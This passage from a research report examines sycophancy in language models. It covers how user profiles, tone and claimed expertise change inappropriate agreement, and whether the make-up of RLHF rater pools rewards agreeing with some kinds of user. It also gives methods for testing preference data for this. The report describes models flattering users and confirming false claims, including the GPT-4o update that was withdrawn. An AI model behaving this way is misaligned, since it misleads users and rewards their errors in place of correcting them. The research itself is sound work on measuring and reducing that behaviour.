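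Among the controls, a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, so a longer prompt does not by itself make models agree more. An equally long conversation with the matching user raised it by 1.7 points, and one with a different user raised it by 2.2. Personal conversation seems to make models slightly more agreeable, whoever it comes from. The profile's effect fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when the technical conversation came between the profile and the message, so a developer should put the cue where the real product would put it.

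The effect of a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and differences are hard to detect when a model's rate is near zero. The seven-step scale helps because it also captures shifts short of agreement, such as from gentle disagreement to neutrality.

How open the user seemed to correction made a much larger difference. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and with 14.0% of those from users who invited it. If the messages written for one group sound more defensive than those for another, tone alone could create a gap. Using identical wording for every group prevents this in a test, but real users word their messages differently, so a model with no gap in the test could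 still agree more often with one group in practice. The models were also tested without extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for products that use it.

### Studies that found little difference between users

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied real users instead of invented ones: 38 American college students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models these conversations, or memory profiles based on them, and asked the models for advice on personal conflicts. They counted an answer as agreeable if it found no fault with the person asking. Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Agreement did not vary with the students' demographics.

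This is evidence against a very large gap between groups, but 38 people are too few to rule out a moderate one. With 19 men and 17 women, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation between users. The students were also similar in age and education, two of the characteristics a developer might most want to test.

The null result on expertise comes from *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of academic exams, and told them that the user believed a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. The user's claimed expertise (beginner, intermediate or expert) changed this rate by at most 4.4% in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the internal representations of the three levels of expertise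 largely overlapped.

Wang and colleagues' models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old. The frontier models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested in 2026 did follow credible sources more than doubtful ones. One of Wang and colleagues' models also agreed with the user 95.1% of the time, which left almost no room for expertise to increase agreement.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* tested nine models, most of them newer, using descriptions of users drawn from a set of 500 that combined random demographic and personality traits. On questions with factual answers, adding a description did not consistently make models more sycophantic, and whether the user challenged the answer mattered more. In open-ended conversations, the descriptions did have effects, but demographic details alone did not account for them. Because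 the traits were random and the analysis averaged over them, the experiment shows the effect of having any description at all, but would not reveal a difference between, for example, men and women.

### How these results can all hold

| Study | What the model learned about the user | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A political description that included the group's views | Comment on contested policy | All 13 models moved towards the group's politics |
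| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | A profile that fitted the claim | Respond to claims labelled for validity | 6.97 points more inappropriate agreement |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | A profile of a different user | Respond to the same claims | No clear change |
| Jain and colleagues | A memory profile from two weeks of use | Advise on personal conflicts | More agreement in some models, with no difference by demographics |
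| Wang and colleagues | A claimed level of expertise | Answer exam questions | Little change |

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their making different comparisons. Jain and colleagues found that user profiles raised agreement, but profiles could raise it equally for everyone, leaving no gap between groups. Fu and colleagues found large differences between groups, but in the models' stances on policy rather than in how much they agreed with users.

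The descriptions also differed in how much they revealed about the user's likely view of the claim. A list of a group's political opinions reveals a lot, as does a profile paired with a message written for that user, but someone's age or claimed expertise reveals little about which wrong answer they will pick in a chemistry exam. A model also has less room to side with the user when it can produce the correct answer than when the question is about a policy dilemma or a family quarrel. Maltbie and Raval, who found a difference between ethnic groups, also found that sycophancy was 41% higher in conversations about philosophy than in those about mathematics, which fits this pattern.

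If this reading is right, accommodation gaps should be largest when the cue suggests what the user believes and the claim is a matter of judgment, and smallest when the cue is irrelevant and the claim is a plain factual error. No study has varied both in one experiment, so this remains a hypothesis. Developers can test both kinds of claim and report the results separately, since a test with only exam questions could miss a gap that appears in personal advice.

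Differences in definition also make the studies hard to compare. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with false claims, praising excessively or withholding criticism. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that mainly measures agreement on facts, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures whether a model protects the user's self-image.

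### Confounds in the set-up

Small details of a prompt can affect a model's agreement more than the cue being tested. Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval's finding that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. In some of the benchmark's prompts, the early objection named a particular answer, while the later one only said that the model was wrong. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. It is easy to make the same mistake with user cues, for example by comparing "I'm a farmer and antibiotics always clear up my flu" with "I'm a designer", because the first also offers personal evidence.

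A prompt detail that is the same for every user can still distort a comparison between models. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question, one model gave in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, but the result is a good reason to repeat a test with several prompt templates before ranking models by their gaps between users.

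Cutting answers short can also create a gap in measured agreement. A model might offer a few sentences of sympathy to a user who mentions old age before correcting the claim, but correct a younger user straight away. If the software stops every answer at 100 words, the grader may see the correction only for the younger user. The tester should record whether each answer was complete, compare the share of incomplete answers between cues, and generate the incomplete answers again with a higher limit.

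AI graders are less reliable on some questions than on others. Gupta and colleagues' grader judged whether a model had given up its answer, and it agreed with the majority of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, GPT-4o judged whether answers accepted the user's framing of a personal conflict. Among the answers on which two human annotators agreed, GPT-4o labelled 51.8% as accepting the framing, while the humans labelled only 30.1% that way. A developer should therefore compare the grader's labels with human labels on the developer's own claims, using enough answers under each cue to see whether the grader's error rate differs between cues.

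The same researchers compared four chatbots in their consumer apps with the corresponding models in developer interfaces. Across four measures of social sycophancy, the overall rate was 81.6% in the ChatGPT app and 63.6% through the developer interface. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps, at 63.8% against 45.4% and 57.4% against 47.1%. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app, at 60.5% against 68.3%. On one measure, which recorded whether a model sided with both parties to a conflict when each told their side, DeepSeek scored 43.0% in the app and 82.3% through the developer interface.

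These comparisons show that developers have to test the app itself to learn what the public experiences. They do not show that the accommodation gap differs between apps and developer interfaces, because they did not vary the kind of user. When testing an app, each message needs a fresh conversation with memory switched off, or details from one invented user may carry over to the next. If the product normally relies on memory, the tester can give each invented user a separate account.

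### From a gap to its cause

Finding a gap in a finished model does not show that raters caused it. Two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, OPT and Pythia, had learned only to predict text, without preference training. Every model in that experiment chose the user's wrong answer at least 46.6% of the time. The models may sometimes have just copied the letter in the prompt, but preference ratings caused none of this behavior in OPT and Pythia. The differences between apps and developer interfaces suggest that choices made after training can also change how readily a model agrees.

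A developer with access to earlier versions of the model can narrow down the cause by running the same test on the versions from just before and just after preference training and comparing log-odds as described earlier. If the gap in how often the model agrees with two kinds of user has grown, the raters are one possible cause, and the developer can then examine the ratings and who gave them.

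## Who the raters are, and how much their identity predicts their judgments

Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on whether different groups of people judge the same answers differently, but very little on whether groups differ in how much they reward agreement with a user. The accommodation gap depends on this second difference.

### What to record about a pool

A developer can't test for group differences later without having kept the right records.

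| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Recruitment: platform, pay, entry tests, and checks that removed people | Entry tests can select people who think like the developer |
| Country and first language | A rater may miss a cue such as dialect, or read politeness differently |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and education | Any test for group differences needs them |
| Politics, and beliefs about the claims in the prompts | Self-agreement depends on what the rater believes |
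| Number of judgments per person | A few busy raters can dominate the data |
| Who wrote each prompt | This separates author-coupled from independent labelling |
| Instructions, and whether raters saw the user cue | Raters can't favour a kind of user they can't recognise |

The number of judgments each person supplies deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose 100 people supply 10,000 comparisons, but five of them supply 1,000 each and the other 95 split the rest evenly. Dividing one by the sum of each person's squared share of the comparisons gives an effective pool of 19 raters. If those five are young men, their individual preferences will look like the preferences of young men in general.

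### What developers disclose

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) contains one of the oldest and fullest accounts of a large developer's raters. It describes the people who rated responses for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, partly based on a screening test that compared their judgments with the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. But to save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the training data can't show how the other contractors would have judged them.

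There is less public information about current models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates how much AI developers disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, well down on the year before, and Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) lists training data among the weak areas. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) named data labour, the work of producing and labelling training data, as an area where most or all developers were opaque. The low scores mean that outsiders have to rely mainly on academic datasets. But a low score doesn't prove that a company keeps poor records of its rater pool, because the indexes cover far more than raters.

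### Users who click, and AI judges

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also raters, though nobody recruited them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it explained that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

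Several things changed at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the clicks. OpenAI also did not report whether the model flattered some users more than others. The episode is relevant to sycophancy in general, and it confirms that a major developer has used clicks in training.

Users' clicks could also produce unequal agreement, because people judge answers to their own messages and choose whether to click at all. If two groups each send half the messages, but one clicks on 3% of the answers it receives and the other on 1%, the first group supplies 75% of the clicks. A company may know little about who these people are, but it can record country, language and clicks per account, and check whether people click more often after the model agrees with them than after it corrects them.

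AI judges also agree with some demographic groups more than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models' ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was with 43,402 human judgments. The models came closest to White and college-educated annotators when they weren't told whose view to take. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the instruction-tuned models were on average 0.047 closer to White annotators than to Black ones. Telling a model to judge as a member of a particular group moved its ratings towards the real judgments of majority groups but away from those of minority groups, so a developer can't balance a pool of AI judges just by giving them different personas.

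### How far a group label predicts a rating

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The sample leaned young and liberal, with 44% aged 18 to 30 and 54% placing themselves on the liberal side, against 19% on the conservative side. The prompts all concerned gender. The responses came from a small model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Men and women probably disagree more about such responses than they would about responses to ordinary requests.

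The researchers analysed the ratings with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed and allows for some people rating higher than others. They report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound bigger than it is. If 50% of women called a response toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. By the same conversion, if 50% of liberals found a response emotionally aware, 56% of conservatives would, and if 50% of White participants did, 59% of Black participants would.

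The researchers estimated 70 effects, of which seven were statistically significant; chance alone would produce three or four. Three of the seven remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests: men saw less stereotypical bias, Black participants saw more sensitivity, and people aged 51 to 60 found the responses less helpful. Country made no significant difference to ratings of any of the five qualities. So some group differences are very likely real, but they are small and scattered.

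Ali and colleagues also found disagreement on 85.3% of items, but they counted any difference on the five-point scale, including "agree" against "strongly agree". If three people rate a response, and each has a 60% chance of giving the typical rating, a 20% chance of going one point higher and a 20% chance of going one point lower, their ratings will not all match about 77% of the time, even though they see the response in much the same way.

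A better guide to what a group label can tell is how well people agree within a group. The researchers measured this for toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. At 0.38, two women rating the same response disagree 62% as much as they would by chance, so knowing that a rater is a woman does little to predict what she will choose. Gender also accounts for little of the variation in toxicity ratings, at most 0.3% on the mixed-effects model's scale, according to a rough calculation from the gender effect.

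A trait that only weakly predicts one rater's choices can still affect training. Over thousands of votes, individual quirks tend to cancel out, but a small lean shared by a whole group does not. The survey is therefore good evidence against inferring a person's judgments from their group, but weaker evidence that the mix of raters does no harm.

For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The dataset links each score to a survey of the person's background and values, so researchers can compare groups. But participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between groups may come from the subjects they chose. For instance, older people talked more about elections and travel, and younger people more about relationships and jobs.

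DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this problem by having many people judge the safety of the same conversations. In one part, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. In the other, a pool of 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. Ali and colleagues had about three raters per item, too few to compare groups on a single response. Even 60 raters, split into two groups of 30, can reliably reveal only very large differences on one item, so group comparisons have to pool many items.

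### Evidence that identity matters little

Some of the variation between raters may not reflect stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same PRISM participant had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. Of 683 such pairs of scores, 20% differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant typed "Hello", got the same greeting back on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Those scores are hard to explain by any value or belief. The way answers were presented may explain some of the inconsistency, since PRISM participants usually scored several models' opening answers side by side, and the same greeting may look better next to a worse answer.

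PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, shows a similar pattern. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

They then tested whether a rater's traits could predict inconsistency. For each person and type of harm, they compared the spread of the ratings with the spread in a random selection of that person's ratings. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The largest demographic effect, for women, was 0.044 on a measure that averages somewhat below 1, and was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the remaining variation, and differences between types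 of harm for about half. A developer therefore can't improve consistency by screening out a demographic group.

This is good evidence that no group is especially careless, but it doesn't show that groups want the same things, because two groups can be equally consistent and still disagree with each other. Inconsistency dilutes whatever differences exist. If a fifth of the choices in the earlier toy model were coin flips, the gap would shrink from 34 points to 27.

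Removing inconsistent raters may also change the pool's opinions, not just its reliability. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. When the researchers drew small panels from that half alone, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts. This is a reason for developers who filter for consistency to record who they removed.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that different groups judge similarly, in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies, and had ten people choose the better course of action in each. In total, 550 raters gave about 23,000 judgments. Women and men each chose the assertive option 49% of the time, as did raters from England and from the United States. Raters from both countries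 chose the empathetic option 42% of the time. Among the larger groups, the biggest difference was by age. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for older people.

These averages could hide disagreement over particular dilemmas. If women favoured assertiveness at work and men favoured it at home, both groups might still average 49%. The researchers didn't break the results down by politics or ethnicity, and most of the raters were British or American. Still, the two studies suggest that age and gender are poor predictors of what a rater will prefer. Ali and colleagues found modest differences even with material likely to divide people, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found hardly any with ordinary dilemmas.

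Raters' working conditions might also affect their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of stressful work, such as reading disturbing material, may lead raters to favor different answers, for example more emotionally validating ones. If many raters work under the same conditions, their choices could shift in the same direction, and collecting more votes would not remove the error. The idea is plausible but untested. Public datasets rarely include the working hours or task histories needed to test it, though a developer could start logging both.

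### From ratings to agreement with users

Most of these results concern ratings in general. If conservatives rate every answer as more emotionally aware than liberals do, that alone won't affect how much a model agrees with anyone, because raising every answer's score equally cancels out in training.

What matters is how raters choose in mixed pairs. Take two groups of raters and two kinds of user who make the same claims:

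log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer = a + bR + cU + dRU

R is 1 for raters from one group and 0 for the other, and U is 1 for one kind of user and 0 for the other. b measures how much more one group of raters rewards agreement, whoever the user is. c measures leniency towards one kind of user that all raters share. d measures how much more lenient or strict one group is towards one kind of user. If the developer assigns prompts to raters at random, and a share w of the raters have R = 1, the reward tilt differs between the two kinds of user by roughly c + dw. Changing the mix of raters then changes the gap only through d. A large b makes the model more sycophantic with everyone. It can also contribute to the gap when raters mostly judge prompts from people like themselves, as they do in author-coupled labelling.

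Neither Ali and colleagues nor Taubenfeld and colleagues measured b, c or d. The closest evidence comes from Stray and colleagues, who found that people gave much higher approval to answers from their own side of a political issue. Those raters had stated their positions on the issues, which is far more informative than their age or gender. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which demographic labels predicted a rater's judgments less well than the rater's own past ratings or values did.

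The gap in the toy model depends heavily on the assumption that a rater's group fully determines their beliefs. Suppose instead that 60% of M raters and 40% of N raters share M users' beliefs, and the rest share N users' beliefs. With the same pool of 80% M raters, training would bring agreement to 42.6% for M users and 35.6% for N users, a gap of 7 points instead of 34. A developer should therefore ask raters what they believe about the claims instead of inferring it from a demographic form.

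### What the raters are for

Which raters a developer should recruit depends on why their judgments should count, and developers seldom explain why. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the designers' standards on the designers' behalf, in cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, so that their decisions bind the developer to some degree even when the developer disagrees.

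| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the work |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Look for agreement among raters |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect raters to agree |
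| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Don't expect raters to agree |

InstructGPT's screening test is suitable for choosing raters who extend the designers' judgment. It would undermine a panel meant to represent the public, because it removes people for disagreeing with the developer. Users who click thumbs-up are also poorly suited to act as an authority. Coyne argues that raters gain authority only as a random or representative group, and people who choose when to vote don't form such a group.

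Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate questions and recruiting raters for each. For sycophancy, one natural split is between whether an answer corrects a false claim and how kindly it does so. Whether antibiotics cure flu is a matter of fact, so the developer should ask people with medical knowledge and let them look things up. Even a perfectly representative panel would be the wrong choice for that question, because if most of the public believed that antibiotics cure flu, the panel would reward the model for agreeing. There is a much stronger case for using a representative panel to judge how gently the model should correct a worried 68-year-old.

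## How to check preference data for rewarded agreement

A developer can check raters' choices for rewarded agreement before training a model on them. Researchers have done this several times for raters as a whole. No known study has checked whether different groups of raters reward agreement with different kinds of user, but existing methods would need only modest changes to test this.

### The first large analysis

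In 2023 Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that an answer wins from a weighted sum of its features, where each weight estimates how much one feature helps when the others are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

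Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

The analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Including truthfulness in the regression helps, but GPT-4 judged truthfulness too. If it missed that an answer was correct, the regression could attribute raters' preference for that answer to its agreement with the user.

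### Sorting the claims by validity

In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their validity grader to three datasets. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded instances: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Raters for Community Alignment chose one answer out of four, so the researchers paired the chosen answer with each of the other three, which gave 32,891 comparisons.

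Their main measure is the win-loss margin, which is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column below uses their separate counts of inappropriate agreement. It covers only comparisons in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, which are close to mixed pairs.

| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable | Margin | Win rate of the inappropriately agreeing answer |
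|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak and conclude that this undermines the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. But ties keep the margins small, and a tied pair gives little evidence about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Even a small margin can matter if training optimizes strongly enough for reward. If the agreeing answer won 58% of the time on every mixed pair, the reward tilt would be 0.32. With β = 2, training would then raise agreement from 30% to 45%.

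Some of the preference for agreeable answers is deserved. In all three datasets, winning answers were less likely than losing ones to challenge a user who was right. Sorting the margins by whether the user's claim is valid helps separate deserved agreement from flattery.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
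| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF has the largest overall margin, but on invalid moral claims Chatbot Arena's margin is about seven times HH-RLHF's. A developer who looked only at the overall figures would worry about the wrong dataset. Even a margin that comes mostly from valid claims carries some risk, because a reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

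Estimates from small slices of a dataset are imprecise, though. Among Community Alignment's American raters, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1%, compared with +1.5% for the whole dataset. That figure comes from 375 comparisons, drawn from about 125 choices. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about +3% to +17%. If the three comparisons from each choice gave no more information than one, it would be −2% to +22%. So Community Alignment may contain some rewarded agreement despite its near-zero average.

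The choice of grader adds further uncertainty. When two other AI models graded the same answers, the overall margins stayed positive in every dataset. But any two graders gave the same verdict on whether an answer was inappropriately agreeable only 71% to 78% of the time. The main grader flagged 42% of answers, while the others flagged 31% and 32%. A developer should have people check the labels in any slice of the data that will affect a decision.

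### Why the datasets might differ

The people who collected Community Alignment took unusual care over both the raters and the answers. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they hired annotators through a labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Annotators went through training and attention tests and explained 44% of their choices in writing. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and annotators wrote every message after the first. About two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English.

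The candidate answers were unusual too. For the first turn, one model wrote three answers together, with instructions to vary the values they expressed, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama. The researchers did this because answers sampled independently tend to express the same values, even when they come from 21 different models. If every answer expresses the same values, raters can't show which values they prefer. Likewise, they can't show a preference for being agreed with if every answer corrects the user. Developers who want to measure that preference should make sure that enough prompts have both an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them.

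It is tempting to conclude that a broader, better-trained pool of raters rewards agreement less. The evidence is consistent with that, but the datasets differ in too many other ways:

- **Instructions.** HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's users voted for whichever answer they preferred.
- **Prompts.** In 37% of Community Alignment's examples, users made claims about themselves, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.
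- **Answers.** Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models. If the more capable model also happens to be more agreeable, votes for its capability will look like votes for agreement.

Comparing the same kind of claim across datasets removes some of the difference in prompts, and the contrast on invalid moral claims remains. But this comparison doesn't remove differences in instructions or answers. Even if the rater pool were proven to affect agreement with users on average, that wouldn't show that raters reward agreement with some users more than others.

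### Warmth, premises and earlier training

Results can also differ between forms of sycophancy in the same data. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, compared preferred and rejected answers in 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets and in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. On the advice requests, 38% of preferred answers validated the user emotionally, against 33% of rejected ones, and 58% of preferred answers avoided direct guidance, against 54% of rejected ones. Both differences were statistically significant, as were the corresponding ones in HH-RLHF.

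The two kinds of answer did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. The rates were 18% and 19% on the advice requests, and 55% for both in HH-RLHF. Accepting a doubtful premise is the closest of the three behaviours to agreeing with a false claim, so these results are better evidence that raters like warmth and hedging than that they like having users' mistakes confirmed.

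Rewarded agreement may also explain less of a model's sycophancy than researchers have assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three openly documented models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

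These are averages over users, so they can't rule out that preference training increased agreement with some users and reduced it with others. They are still a good reason to check the fine-tuning examples too. Those examples have no losing answer to compare, but a developer can count how often their answers accept false claims from each kind of user.

### A test for unequal reward

To find out whether a group of raters favours agreement with a particular kind of user, a developer needs comparisons that cross the two. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) suggests a related step for populations with polarised preferences, which is to give the preference model information about the rater, such as age or location. The test below adds information about the user:

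1. Select prompts in which the user makes an invalid or unsupported claim, and keep only mixed pairs.
2. For each comparison, record the rater's group, the user cue, and whether the rater could see the cue.
3. Measure how the two answers differ in length, in tone, and in accuracy on points other than the disputed claim.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the rater chose the agreeing answer.
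5. Treat choices by the same person as related when calculating uncertainty, which statisticians call clustering by rater.

The restriction on accuracy in step 3 is necessary because the agreeing answer is, by definition, wrong about the claim. Controlling for that error would remove the effect the test is meant to measure.

The regression extends the earlier formula for the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer:

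log-odds = a + bR + cU + dRU + controls

For the toy model's two groups, M and N, R is +½ for M raters and −½ for N raters, and U is +½ for M users and −½ for N users. With this coding, b and c are averages over both groups of users and both groups of raters.

As before, b compares the two groups of raters, c is the leniency towards M users that all raters share, and d is how much more M raters favour M users over N users than N raters do. The constant a measures how much raters favour agreement overall.

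The proposed mechanism shows up in the interaction, d. In the toy model, b and c are both zero and d is 2.5, so an analyst who averages over either users or raters sees no differences within the other group.

When the two kinds of user make different claims, a positive d could reflect either self-agreement or leniency towards similar people. Adding each rater's own belief about the claim to the regression helps separate the two. If d then falls close to zero, self-agreement is the likely explanation. Showing raters the same claim and answers under both cues separates them more cleanly.

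The developer should also run the regression without the controls. Suppose M raters like warm answers, and the agreeing answers to M users are warmer. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to favour agreement with M users, even though the raters were responding to tone. Leaving out the controls gives an estimate of what the reward model might learn, and adding them helps to show why. If groups differ in how much they like length or warmth, the regression should estimate the controls' effects separately for each group. Otherwise, that difference could be mistaken for a positive d.

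### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer about half the time in each of the four combinations of rater and user, and the developer wants to detect an interaction of five percentage points. For example, M raters might choose agreement 52.5% of the time for M users and 50% for N users, while N raters choose it 50% of the time for M users and 52.5% for N users.

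With n independent comparisons in each cell, the variance of each cell's rate is 0.25/n. The interaction combines four such rates, so its variance is 1/n. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the interaction must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

n = 2.8² / 0.05² ≈ 3,140

That makes about 12,560 comparisons in all. An interaction of ten points would need only a quarter as many.

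Ratings from the same person are not independent, so the test needs more comparisons. If each rater judges m pairs from one cell, and ρ is the correlation between two of that rater's choices, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the test needs about 6,100 comparisons per cell. The increase is smaller if every rater judges responses to both kinds of user, because a rater's general preference for agreement then cancels out. Reusing the same claims creates a similar dependence, so the developer needs many different claims as well as many raters.

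Five points is a demanding target, but much smaller interactions would have little practical effect. At β = 2, with starting agreement of 30%, a five-point interaction would produce a gap of only about 2.5 points if the share of M raters rose from 50% to 80%.

### What public datasets can support

| Dataset | Raters' backgrounds | Several raters per prompt | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | No | Choices are not linked to individual raters |
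| Chatbot Arena | No | No | Voters judge answers to their own prompts |
| PRISM | Yes | No | Participants judge answers to their own prompts |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Yes, for some prompts | Shared prompts need suitable claims and user cues |

When people judge answers to their own prompts, M raters see only M users and N raters see only N users, so two of the four rater-user cells are empty. The difference between the other two equals b + c and contains no information about d, however many comparisons the dataset has. In the DICES dataset, many raters judged each conversation, but they rated its safety rather than choosing between answers.

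Community Alignment comes closest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sample from it contains about 4,300 comparisons in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, about a third of the minimum needed to detect a five-point interaction. Many of these come from the same choice as another comparison or from prompts that raters wrote themselves. The full dataset is several times larger, but an analyst would still have to find enough shared prompts that contain both a false claim and a clue to who the user is.

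Collecting the missing judgments may be easier. A developer could take PRISM prompts written by people whose backgrounds are known, find those with false claims, and write two answers to each, one that agrees with the claim and one that corrects it. Raters from both groups could then judge all the answers. Collecting new judgments for all four cells would also avoid mixing judgments made under PRISM's instructions with those made under the developer's.

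### Tracing agreement to particular labels

If the test finds a problem, the developer will want to know which labels are responsible. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For any measurable property f of a reward model, the influence of comparison i is:

influence of i on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

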